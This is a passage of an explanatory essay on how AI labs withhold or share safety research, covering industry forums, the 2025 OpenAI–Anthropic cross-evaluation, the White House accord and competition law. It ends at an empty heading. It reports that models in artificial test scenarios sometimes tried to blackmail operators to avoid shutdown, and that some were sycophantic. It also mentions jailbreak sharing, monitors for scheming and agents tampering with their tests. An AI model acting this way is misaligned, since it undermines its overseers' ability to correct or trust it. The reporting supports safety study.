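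Companies have the strongest commercial reason to withhold the methods that improve their products, and these are also the methods with the most capability spillover. When a company doesn't publish one, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is being responsible, protecting its profits, or both. Its treatment of other methods is better evidence. If it also withholds tests and filters that add no capability, it probably isn't withholding them to prevent spillover. If it says a method is too dangerous to share but uses it to sell a better model, it is at least not trying to slow down the frontier.

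### What secrecy costs

One drawback of withholding safety methods is duplicated work. If three labs each spend a year developing the same method in secret, two of those years could have gone into something else. Researchers outside the labs have to guess what the labs are doing, so they may repeat it, or leave an obvious problem alone because they wrongly assume a lab is working on it. Some of the repetition is useful, since a second team may find that the result fails on a different model. A lab that has to develop its own method may also understand it better and apply it more carefully than one that copies it from a paper.

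The loss of outside criticism is harder to measure. MIRI probably lost less of it than a large AI company would, because few outsiders had engaged closely with MIRI's research when it was public. A company that uses a faulty safety method in a product with hundreds of millions of users has much more to gain from outside scrutiny.

The most direct harm of withholding a safety method is that rivals keep releasing models without it. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok publicly called itself "MechaHitler". *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that this may have done some good, because an embarrassing but limited failure can build support for stricter rules. That is a poor reason to withhold a method, since nobody can ensure that a rival's next failure will be as limited.

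There are also good reasons unrelated to spillover to withhold some safety research. Instructions for bypassing a released model's safeguards immediately help criminals. Published descriptions of misbehaving AI could also end up in the training data of later models and make them more likely to misbehave, an effect the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". Turner doesn't think pessimists should stop publishing because of it, and suggests developers filter their training data instead.

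### Between publication and silence

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, examines how biology, computer security and nuclear research handle dangerous information, and recommends three practices for AI labs. A review board with members from the safety and security teams would assess the risk of catastrophe. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire before publishing a paper or sharing a model. Labs would also store findings in private, timestamped repositories. The table adds other options and shows who has used each.

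| Option | Who has used it |
|---|---|
| Review before release | Google DeepMind, where researchers have to convince several colleagues; Anthropic, for difficult cases; Conjecture, whose policy also requires approval from outsiders |
| Questionnaire about possible harms | The developers of representation engineering, who answered Hendrycks and Mazeika's questions in their paper |
| Private repository with dates | No leading AI lab appears to have announced one |
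| Delayed publication | Google DeepMind, for six months |
| Staged release, from weaker to stronger versions | OpenAI, which released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 |
| Sharing with selected recipients | Conjecture, for its "private" projects; members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |

Several of these practices apply to research in general or to whole models. If the people who sell the model also sit on the review board, the board can block a paper for commercial reasons and claim it did so for safety. A questionnaire takes little effort, but researchers may miss the most important risk in their own work. The outside reviewers that Conjecture wanted would help with both problems, although each one is another person who could leak the secret.

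A dated private record of a method could make it easier for researchers to delay publication. Scientists often hurry to publish because they want credit for being first, and a reliable date would let them prove later that they were. The record would not help a rival that needs the method now.

Wasil and colleagues point out that a lab can publish a secret later but can't take back a published result. This favours waiting when the lab is very unsure. However, waiting isn't fully reversible either, because other developers lose months in which they could have used the method. MIRI accepted this in 2018, noting that a late release gives others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

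If the obstacle is the work of writing a paper, none of these options is needed, and short notes on unfinished results would help more. Some labs already publish such notes on their blogs, and Conjecture chose a similar remedy. *On closed-door AI safety research* acknowledges that a law requiring companies to publish safety research could backfire, because companies might relabel the research as capabilities work or do less of it.

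### How long does a secret last?

Ideas spread between labs even without a deliberate leak. The essay quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which helps labs in the same city more than labs in China. Rivals can also rediscover a method independently, and AI systems may now be making rediscovery much faster.

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measured tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimated the length of task that models can complete half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. For public models it is now up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and it doubles about every 3.6 months.

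METR did not study how long secrets last, so what follows is an inference. If the trend continues, the time in months until a model can complete a task that would take a person $W$ hours is

$$t = 3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{W}{27}\right)$$

For a method that a skilled person could reinvent in 100 hours, this gives about seven months, not much longer than DeepMind's embargo. For a method that would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, it gives 19 months.

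These figures could be too long, because people working with AI systems can rediscover a method before a model could do so alone. They could also be too short, because inventing an alignment method is much harder than succeeding half the time on tasks with checkable answers, since it may be hard to tell whether the method works. Someone also has to think of looking for it. Even a short period of secrecy can matter, because a rival three months behind misses more progress when the field is moving faster.

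Rivals will probably look hardest for methods that improve their products. If so, they will be quickest to find techniques like RLHF, which labs have the most reason to withhold because of spillover. Methods that add cost but no capability will stay secret longest, because few competitors will be trying to find them. Withholding one of these methods prevents almost no spillover and may leave rivals without it for years.

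## What arrangements exist for pooling safety research among labs?

A lab that doesn't want to publish a safety method can share it privately with a few competitors. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have set up several arrangements for working together on safety, and in autumn 2026 they agreed to more. Almost all of these deal with attacks, tests, audits or incidents. A lab can learn from them that its model cheats or gives dangerous advice, but it still has to work out how to train a better one.

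### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about AI risks across the industry, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Days later, four of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, listed the same six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

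In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- capabilities of concern, such as skills that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack

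Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. The forum had already tried sharing on a small scale by alerting researchers at other companies to members' publications, including one from Anthropic on several jailbreaks.

Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The forum had also used the agreement to write guidance, with test data, on how models should handle biology and computer-security questions that could be innocent or dangerous.

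The safety protocols might include training methods, but the forum has not described them, and none of its three categories covers training methods. A developer can still use a collection of jailbreaks in training, by teaching its model to refuse most of the prompts and testing it on the rest. Sharing jailbreaks adds almost nothing to a rival's capabilities, which may be why competitors were willing to start with them.

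Outsiders can't tell how much good the agreement has done, because the forum has not published how often members share information or whether any of them changed a model as a result. The full agreement isn't public either, and a contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not find out whether or how anyone would enforce it. Since sharing is voluntary, a member that finds an embarrassing weakness can presumably keep quiet about it. But the same contributor thought the forum could also help labs share research on catastrophic risks, not just information about attacks. A company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers show other labs a paper on these risks that they would not let them publish, because there is less danger of bad publicity.

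The forum also manages the AI Safety Fund. The forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran it until 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing and the forum took over. The fund pays outside researchers and at first supported only work on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

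In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several tests of biological and cyber risks. The grant closest to an alignment technique went to Apollo Research, for monitors that look for scheming in an AI agent's behaviour without examining its internal workings.

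The companies are pooling money here, but not their own unpublished research. The $10 million is also small compared with the $30 billion or more that OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking from private investors in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results that August in two reports, both called *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

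Each company used the other's commercial developer API. Both relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests, but neither handed over its model's weights, training data or training methods.

OpenAI tested whether Claude models resisted jailbreaks and followed an operator's rules when a user tried to override them, and whether they made up facts or schemed. The models followed the operator's rules well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. When asked hard factual questions without web access, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined much less often but gave more wrong answers. Neither balance is obviously better, because declining to answer avoids errors but doesn't help the user.

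Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to sabotage work without getting caught. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with things like making drugs or biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. In artificial scenarios that gave them a strong motive and a clear opportunity, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their operators to avoid being shut down.

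The comparison between companies is rough. A lab usually designs its tests while studying its own models, so those models may do well because the lab has already fixed the faults the tests reveal, or badly because the tests concentrate on their known weaknesses. A competitor's tests are useful because they were designed around other models and look for faults the lab hasn't thought of. But all the models were already on sale, so the exercise could not stop a dangerous release.

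The arrangement depended only on goodwill. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing its staff of breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. The dispute shows why labs are wary even of letting rivals run tests. The exercise's lasting products are the two reports and some of the tools. Anthropic later released Petri, free software that automates test conversations, so other developers can now run similar tests without a partner.

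### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made a much bigger promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details in individual agreements, but the charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

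Under the clause, OpenAI would drop out of the race and assist the leading project, possibly with training methods, staff and computing power. Under the break-even rule, spillover that helps a rival deploy first does no harm if the rival is at least as safe as the lab that shares, and the clause applies only to projects that OpenAI considers safety-conscious. The help might still bring AGI sooner, but the leading project would be under less pressure to hurry.

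The promise in OpenAI's charter is weak because OpenAI decides whether a project qualifies and how close it is to building AGI. The charter is not a contract with Anthropic or anyone else, so a rival would have little hope of enforcing it in court. The promise came closest to being tested in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. According to press reports, the board asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and Amodei declined. The board made this approach during a leadership crisis, and the reports did not link it to the charter.

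There is no sign that OpenAI has ever acted on the clause. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026, while the two companies were discussing safety standards, both were heading towards record-breaking stock-market listings, although OpenAI had postponed its own. Directors who answer to outside shareholders would find it hard to give up the company's main business to help a competitor. Several labs are also close together at the frontier, and each could argue that the others should assist it.

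### The planned Standards Authority

The standards talks grew out of a proposal to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe FINRA as an industry-funded body that oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised equivalent for AI in April, and Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a mostly industry-funded body that would test the most powerful systems before release.

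Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. By the end of the month the three companies had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that it would have no government oversight. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

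The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has announced what it could do to a company that ignored the standards.

US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI developer, by contrast, could refuse to join the new authority, or leave when a test threatened to delay a profitable model. The authority might still have some influence if large customers or insurers insisted on its approval.

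Amodei also proposed giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to leading labs, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a lab could see how it trains its models, which people testing a finished model can't. If the same evaluators worked at several labs, they could notice that one lab had solved a problem another was still struggling with. Whether they could say so would depend on their confidentiality agreements, and a lab that feared losing its trade secrets would probably insist on strict ones.

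### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

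- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety.

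Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

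In October the government's new AI task force told the labs to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). A Frontier Model Forum (2026) issue brief distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. A company typically files an incident report to tell an authority about something that has already gone wrong. Developers share information with each other or with a government, before or after any incident, to learn about a shared risk. If a company reports only to the government, its competitors may learn nothing.

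The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

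The audits will probably reveal a lot about each company's training, but under the accord the auditors report to that company's board, not to the other signatories. The roadmaps will be more widely available. A rival might learn from a roadmap that a company plans to monitor all its training runs, but not how to build the monitor.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November 2026. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

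### Which arrangements cover training methods?

None of the arrangements now operating is known to require labs to exchange training methods.

| Arrangement | Who could enforce it | Does it cover training methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | No known enforcer | Not in its three categories, though "safety protocols" might include some |
| AI Safety Fund | The fund, through its grants | Only methods that grantees develop |
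| 2025 cross-testing | Neither company, except by withdrawing | No |
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI itself | Probably, if OpenAI ever acted on it |
| Standards Authority | Not yet decided | Not in the reported plans |
| White House accord | Nobody, by law | Not required, but companies could discuss them at their meetings |
| Paris Call | Nobody | No |

The accord's meetings on best practices are probably the most likely place for an exchange to begin. But a best practice can be very general. From "Train agents not to tamper with their tests", a rival learns what to aim for, but not the data, settings or tacit knowledge that make the training work. Labs probably still learn more of each other's training methods from published papers and employees who change jobs than from any formal arrangement.

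### A joint laboratory

Several proposals would have labs do research together instead of just comparing results. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Governments would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models for safety research. The paper warns that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most powerful systems, and suggests letting them hold positions at both the project and a company. Companies might also refuse access to their models for security or commercial reasons.

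A laboratory that only does safety research still depends on developers to use its methods. The Multinational AGI Consortium, another proposal from 2023, avoids this problem by having a single international organisation build the most advanced AI, while governments forbid everyone else to do so. Spillover would matter much less because no rival could legally use it to build frontier systems. But the plan gives one organisation a great deal of power, and if it makes a serious mistake, there will be no safer system from another developer to fall back on. The plan also requires governments to accept far more than any of them has so far.

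The American chip industry offers a precedent for limited pooling of research. In 1987, 14 companies founded a research consortium called Sematech, and the US government paid about half the cost. The companies had planned to develop manufacturing processes together but were reluctant to reveal their own, so Sematech ended up working mainly on the equipment they all bought from suppliers. AI labs might likewise find it easier to build testing software or interpretability tools together than to pool the training methods that distinguish their products.

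The economists Irwin and Klenow estimated in 1996 that Sematech reduced its members' research spending by about 9%, probably because they duplicated less of each other's work. A similar saving would help AI safety only if labs spent the money on more safety research. If they spent it on capabilities instead, pooling could reduce the total amount of safety research.

### Research funded through mutual insurance

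A mutual insurer belongs to the companies it insures. If AI developers owned one, an accident at any of them would cost all of them money, so they would have a shared reason to pay for research that prevents accidents.

Suppose a safety project costs $c$ and reduces the expected claims against each of $n$ developers by $L$. A developer acting alone will pay for it only if $L > c$, but the developers gain as a group whenever

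$$nL > c$$

A $30 million project that saves each of five developers $10 million isn't worth funding alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays $6 million and comes out $4 million ahead.

Sharing losses also creates moral hazard. If the five split every claim equally, a developer whose model causes $100 million of damage pays only $20 million of it. The insurer therefore has to inspect its members and charge the riskier ones more.

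American nuclear power companies share lessons from accidents and near misses through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO also inspects their plants, and their mutual insurer uses its ratings when setting premiums. Trout suggests that governments could design compulsory insurance for AI developers to encourage them to form a mutual or a specialised insurer.

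In 1979 most power companies were local monopolies, so an operator that taught another how to run a reactor more safely did not lose customers to it. AI labs compete for the same customers worldwide, so an AI mutual could more easily fund research on tests, monitors and ways of limiting damage than on methods that also make a better product. It would also do little about disasters too large for any group of companies to pay for.

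### Shared licences

A lab could also let competitors use a method under a licence. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and let other car makers use the patent without paying. A seat belt doesn't make a rival's car faster, so Volvo gave away little except its safety advantage. If an alignment technique also improves the product, the licence could require rivals to use the safety part as well as the useful part, submit to audits and share any improvements they make.

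If such conditions worked, they would turn a method into a package that does well under the break-even rule, because a rival could gain the capability only by adopting the safety measures too. Enforcing them would be difficult. Once a lab has published an idea, anyone can use it unless the lab holds a patent, and patents take years to obtain. If the lab instead keeps the method secret and discloses it under contract, it still has to find out whether a rival is complying, and it is often hard to tell from a finished model how it was trained. An outside auditor who can inspect training runs could check, so these licences would work better if the accord's audits are thorough.

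Companies can also license their methods to one another through a pool. In 1917 the US government pushed aircraft makers into a patent pool because rival patents were delaying wartime production. Members could use all the pooled patents for a fixed fee per aircraft. In AI the main obstacle is secrecy, not patents, so a pool would have to require members to explain their methods. Members would also have a reason to contribute the methods they valued least.

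### Who gets a say?

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules but objected to the largest companies writing them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

One reason for the complaint is the cost of complying with standards. A $5 million set of tests takes 0.05% of revenue for a company that makes $10 billion, but 10% for one that makes $50 million. Some rules are also harder for open-weight developers to follow. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block a newly discovered jailbreak the same day. An open-weight developer can fix its next model but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A standard that required quick repairs would therefore favour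 closed models, even if unintentionally.

Standards could avoid the first problem by applying only to models above a certain capability level, so small companies with weaker models would face few costs. This would help an open-weight developer near the frontier less. A strict standard may be justified for such a developer because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it has spread, but the argument would be more convincing if the developer's competitors hadn't written the standard alone.

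Leaving developers out of the forum also limits the safety benefit, because they don't receive the jailbreak collections that members do. Some of them could benefit from these collections, including xAI, whose Grok 4.7 had among the worst results in Gray Swan's comparison. Membership doesn't guarantee good results, though, since a model from Google, a founding member, did even worse.

The forum plans to test sharing information with frontier developers that aren't members. Opening the exchange to everyone would be risky because members share working attacks. The forum could, for example, give all developers the tests and fixes but restrict the most dangerous attacks to those that can keep them secure.

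### Can AI companies police themselves?

Critics of the autumn agreements doubt that companies in a race will restrain themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after several labs disclosed hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client.

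An essay on the legal site Lawfare defends government-supervised self-regulation. It argues that AI risk is partly a collective action problem, in which each company would be more cautious if the others were too but doesn't want to go first, and that a body with power over all of them could solve this. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes the complaint that bodies like FINRA are opaque and unaccountable, but argues that the model may suit AI because the technology changes faster than the federal government can write rules.

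The nuclear industry's experience supports the supervised version. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) then told the owner's board that its managers were failing, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO knew the plant well and could speak more bluntly than a regulator, but its criticism carried weight partly because the plant could not reopen without the government's permission. The Standards Authority would have comparable technical knowledge but no regulator behind it. That could change, since the accord accepts that laws may eventually replace some of its promises.

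### Free riding

A developer can benefit from pooled research without paying for it. In the insurance example, if one of the five developers leaves and the others publish their results, the remaining four each pay $7.5 million and come out $2.5 million ahead, while the one that left gains the full $10 million. If a second leaves, the other three break even and may cancel the project.

Excluding developers that don't pay, the usual answer to free riding, makes less sense for safety methods, because a developer that funds them usually wants its rivals to use them. Keeping a careless developer from using a free method harms the public as well as the developer. Governments or philanthropic donors could instead pay part of the cost, as they did for Sematech and the AI Safety Fund, so that the research continues even if some companies contribute nothing.

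Free riding on restraint is more harmful than free riding on research. If three labs each delay a model for a month of testing and a fourth doesn't, the fourth may win customers from all of them, and the public gets an untested model anyway. Paying for more research doesn't remove that advantage. To remove it, the fourth lab would have to lose something by skipping the test, such as its insurance, its large customers or its legal right to release the model.

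## Does competition law allow rival labs to share safety methods?

Competition law is much more tolerant of rival labs sharing safety methods than of rival labs agreeing to delay their models, although some people in the industry say that fear of lawsuits still discourages sharing. Labs that worry a competitor will skip safety testing and take their customers could all agree to hold back their models until the tests are done, but competition law is likely to forbid such an agreement.

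### Why agreements between competitors are suspect

Competition gives companies a reason to improve their products and keep prices down. If two labs agree on prices, or on when to release their next models, their customers lose those benefits. Exchanging information can have a similar effect, even without an agreement. A lab that learns its rival's next model is a year away can postpone its own upgrade.

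According to Singh, who writes on competition law, the US Justice Department has made clear that exchanging information can be illegal by itself. Singh also worries about companies left out of an exchange. Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to its Claude Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Google could use the model to secure its browser, while competitors without early access couldn't.

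Companies can also use joint safety work to avoid competing on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, which had been researching pollution controls together and sharing the patents. It accused them of agreeing to delay the devices, and they settled without admitting that they had. AI labs that share all their safety methods could face a similar temptation, because none of them could win customers by finding a better method.

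### The American rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". It applies only if two or more parties agree, so a lab doesn't break it by deciding alone to publish a method or delay a model.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same thing.

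Losing an antitrust suit is expensive because private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If customers prove that an agreement cost them $100 million, the companies owe them $300 million.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lowers the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement, their liability is limited to actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, and Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that well-drafted AI safety projects could qualify. But the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. It also generally excludes any requirement to share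 inventions from outside the project, which would be a problem for a pool that required labs to contribute their existing methods.

Since 2004 the Act has given similar protection to bodies that set technical standards, as long as their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part in it, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could not rely on it even if the planned Standards Authority qualified.

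Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review" before they start. They describe their plan, and the department tells them by letter whether it currently intends to challenge it. Singh notes that a favourable letter doesn't rule out later action but makes it much less likely. The letter also doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. A review can take months, though the department answered quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together on protective equipment.

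### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If an agreement's object is plainly anticompetitive, as with price fixing, regulators don't have to prove it caused harm. Article 101 mentions agreements that limit "technical development", so it could easily apply to a deal to slow down AI. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

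An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be necessary to achieve that benefit, and the companies must still face real competition.

Joint research often meets these conditions, and a 2023 regulation automatically exempts many projects. Competitors qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25% and each gets full access to the final results, among other requirements. They lose the exemption if they also agree to limit output or to stop independent research in unrelated fields. The leading labs may well have a combined share above 25%, depending on how regulators define the market. Exceeding the limit wouldn't make their project illegal, but they would have to show that it met the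 four conditions. They would have a better case if they brought different skills, for example if one was good at interpretability and the other at training agents.

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the talks. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other joint work, such as developing software to control the dose of cleaning fluid. By the same reasoning, labs could develop a safety method together but could not agree that none of them would improve on it.

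### Four ways to handle a safety method

A lab that publishes a training method for making models more honest takes very little legal risk, because it acts alone and no one is denied access. But if it also announced that it would delay its next model as long as its competitors did the same, and they publicly accepted, a court might treat the exchange as an agreement.

Giving the method privately to two rivals is riskier, although a US court would probably apply the rule of reason. The rivals' models become more honest, which benefits their customers. But the engineers might also discuss prices, launch dates or what their unreleased models can do, and a fourth developer might complain about being shut out. Its complaint would be stronger if the method also made models more useful, so a method with a large capability spillover would be harder to share selectively. The lab could reduce both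 risks by keeping sales staff out of the meetings and offering the method to other developers on the same terms.

A joint research project can be legally safer than a private briefing, even though the labs work together more closely. Labs in a joint project can notify the US authorities and avoid triple damages, and in Europe they may qualify for the exemption. Informal calls between engineers fit these rules less easily, because the US notification requires a written agreement. A joint project becomes riskier if the labs promise to use only the joint method or to stop looking for better ones.

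Labs take by far the most risk when they agree to delay a product until it uses the method. Suppose three labs promise not to release their next models until all three have had the honesty training. If this takes four months, customers can't buy a better model from any of them during that time. A US court could treat the agreement as a limit on output, which is illegal per se, and the Act on joint research would give no protection. In Europe, the labs would be limiting technical development.

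Safety is also a weak defence. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs could not count on a court being more sympathetic about AI, although Felstead suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that one might be, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't customers.

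The legal risk depends partly on how the labs design the delay. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement, but each may abandon the delay as soon as another goes ahead. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause, they have a better defence. A direct agreement with checks and penalties would be most likely to hold, but Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed. OpenAI's charter raises a related problem, because the company could lawfully decide by itself to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, but if it also agreed with the rival on how to help, a court might see a deal to reduce output.

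Governments could remove most of the difficulty by requiring the delay, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

### Do the labs need an exemption?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that some useful coordination between labs was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied the same day that OpenAI didn't think companies had to wait for an exemption. According to Claims Journal, Lehane went further on 15 September, saying OpenAI saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to coordinate on safety.

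The two companies may disagree less than it seems. Lehane was talking about safety work in general, and labs can lawfully do much of that. Amodei also wanted companies to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, which is much closer to the delay agreement.

Three days after Lehane spoke, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through Amodei's essay and the other leaders' public replies, and that the slowdown would make the subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for a general idea may not be enough.

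Officials mostly reacted with suspicion. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out. Republican senator Josh Hawley also said he would not support an exemption. By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Another senior US official was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

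Some members of Congress want an antitrust exemption. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to protect companies that share information or help each other with serious AI risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers advised the bill's sponsors, the bill would even cover agreed delays if the companies notified the Justice Department first. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks.

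Companies would also need internal controls to limit their use of what they received for other purposes. This requirement is, in effect, a legal limit on capability spillover. It could work for a list of jailbreaks, but it would be hard to apply to a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful.

Supporters tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, but Claims Journal reported in September that no AI proposal had much chance of passing in 2026. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, the model for the proposed exemption, has been temporarily extended until 11 December, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

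### How much does the law deter sharing?

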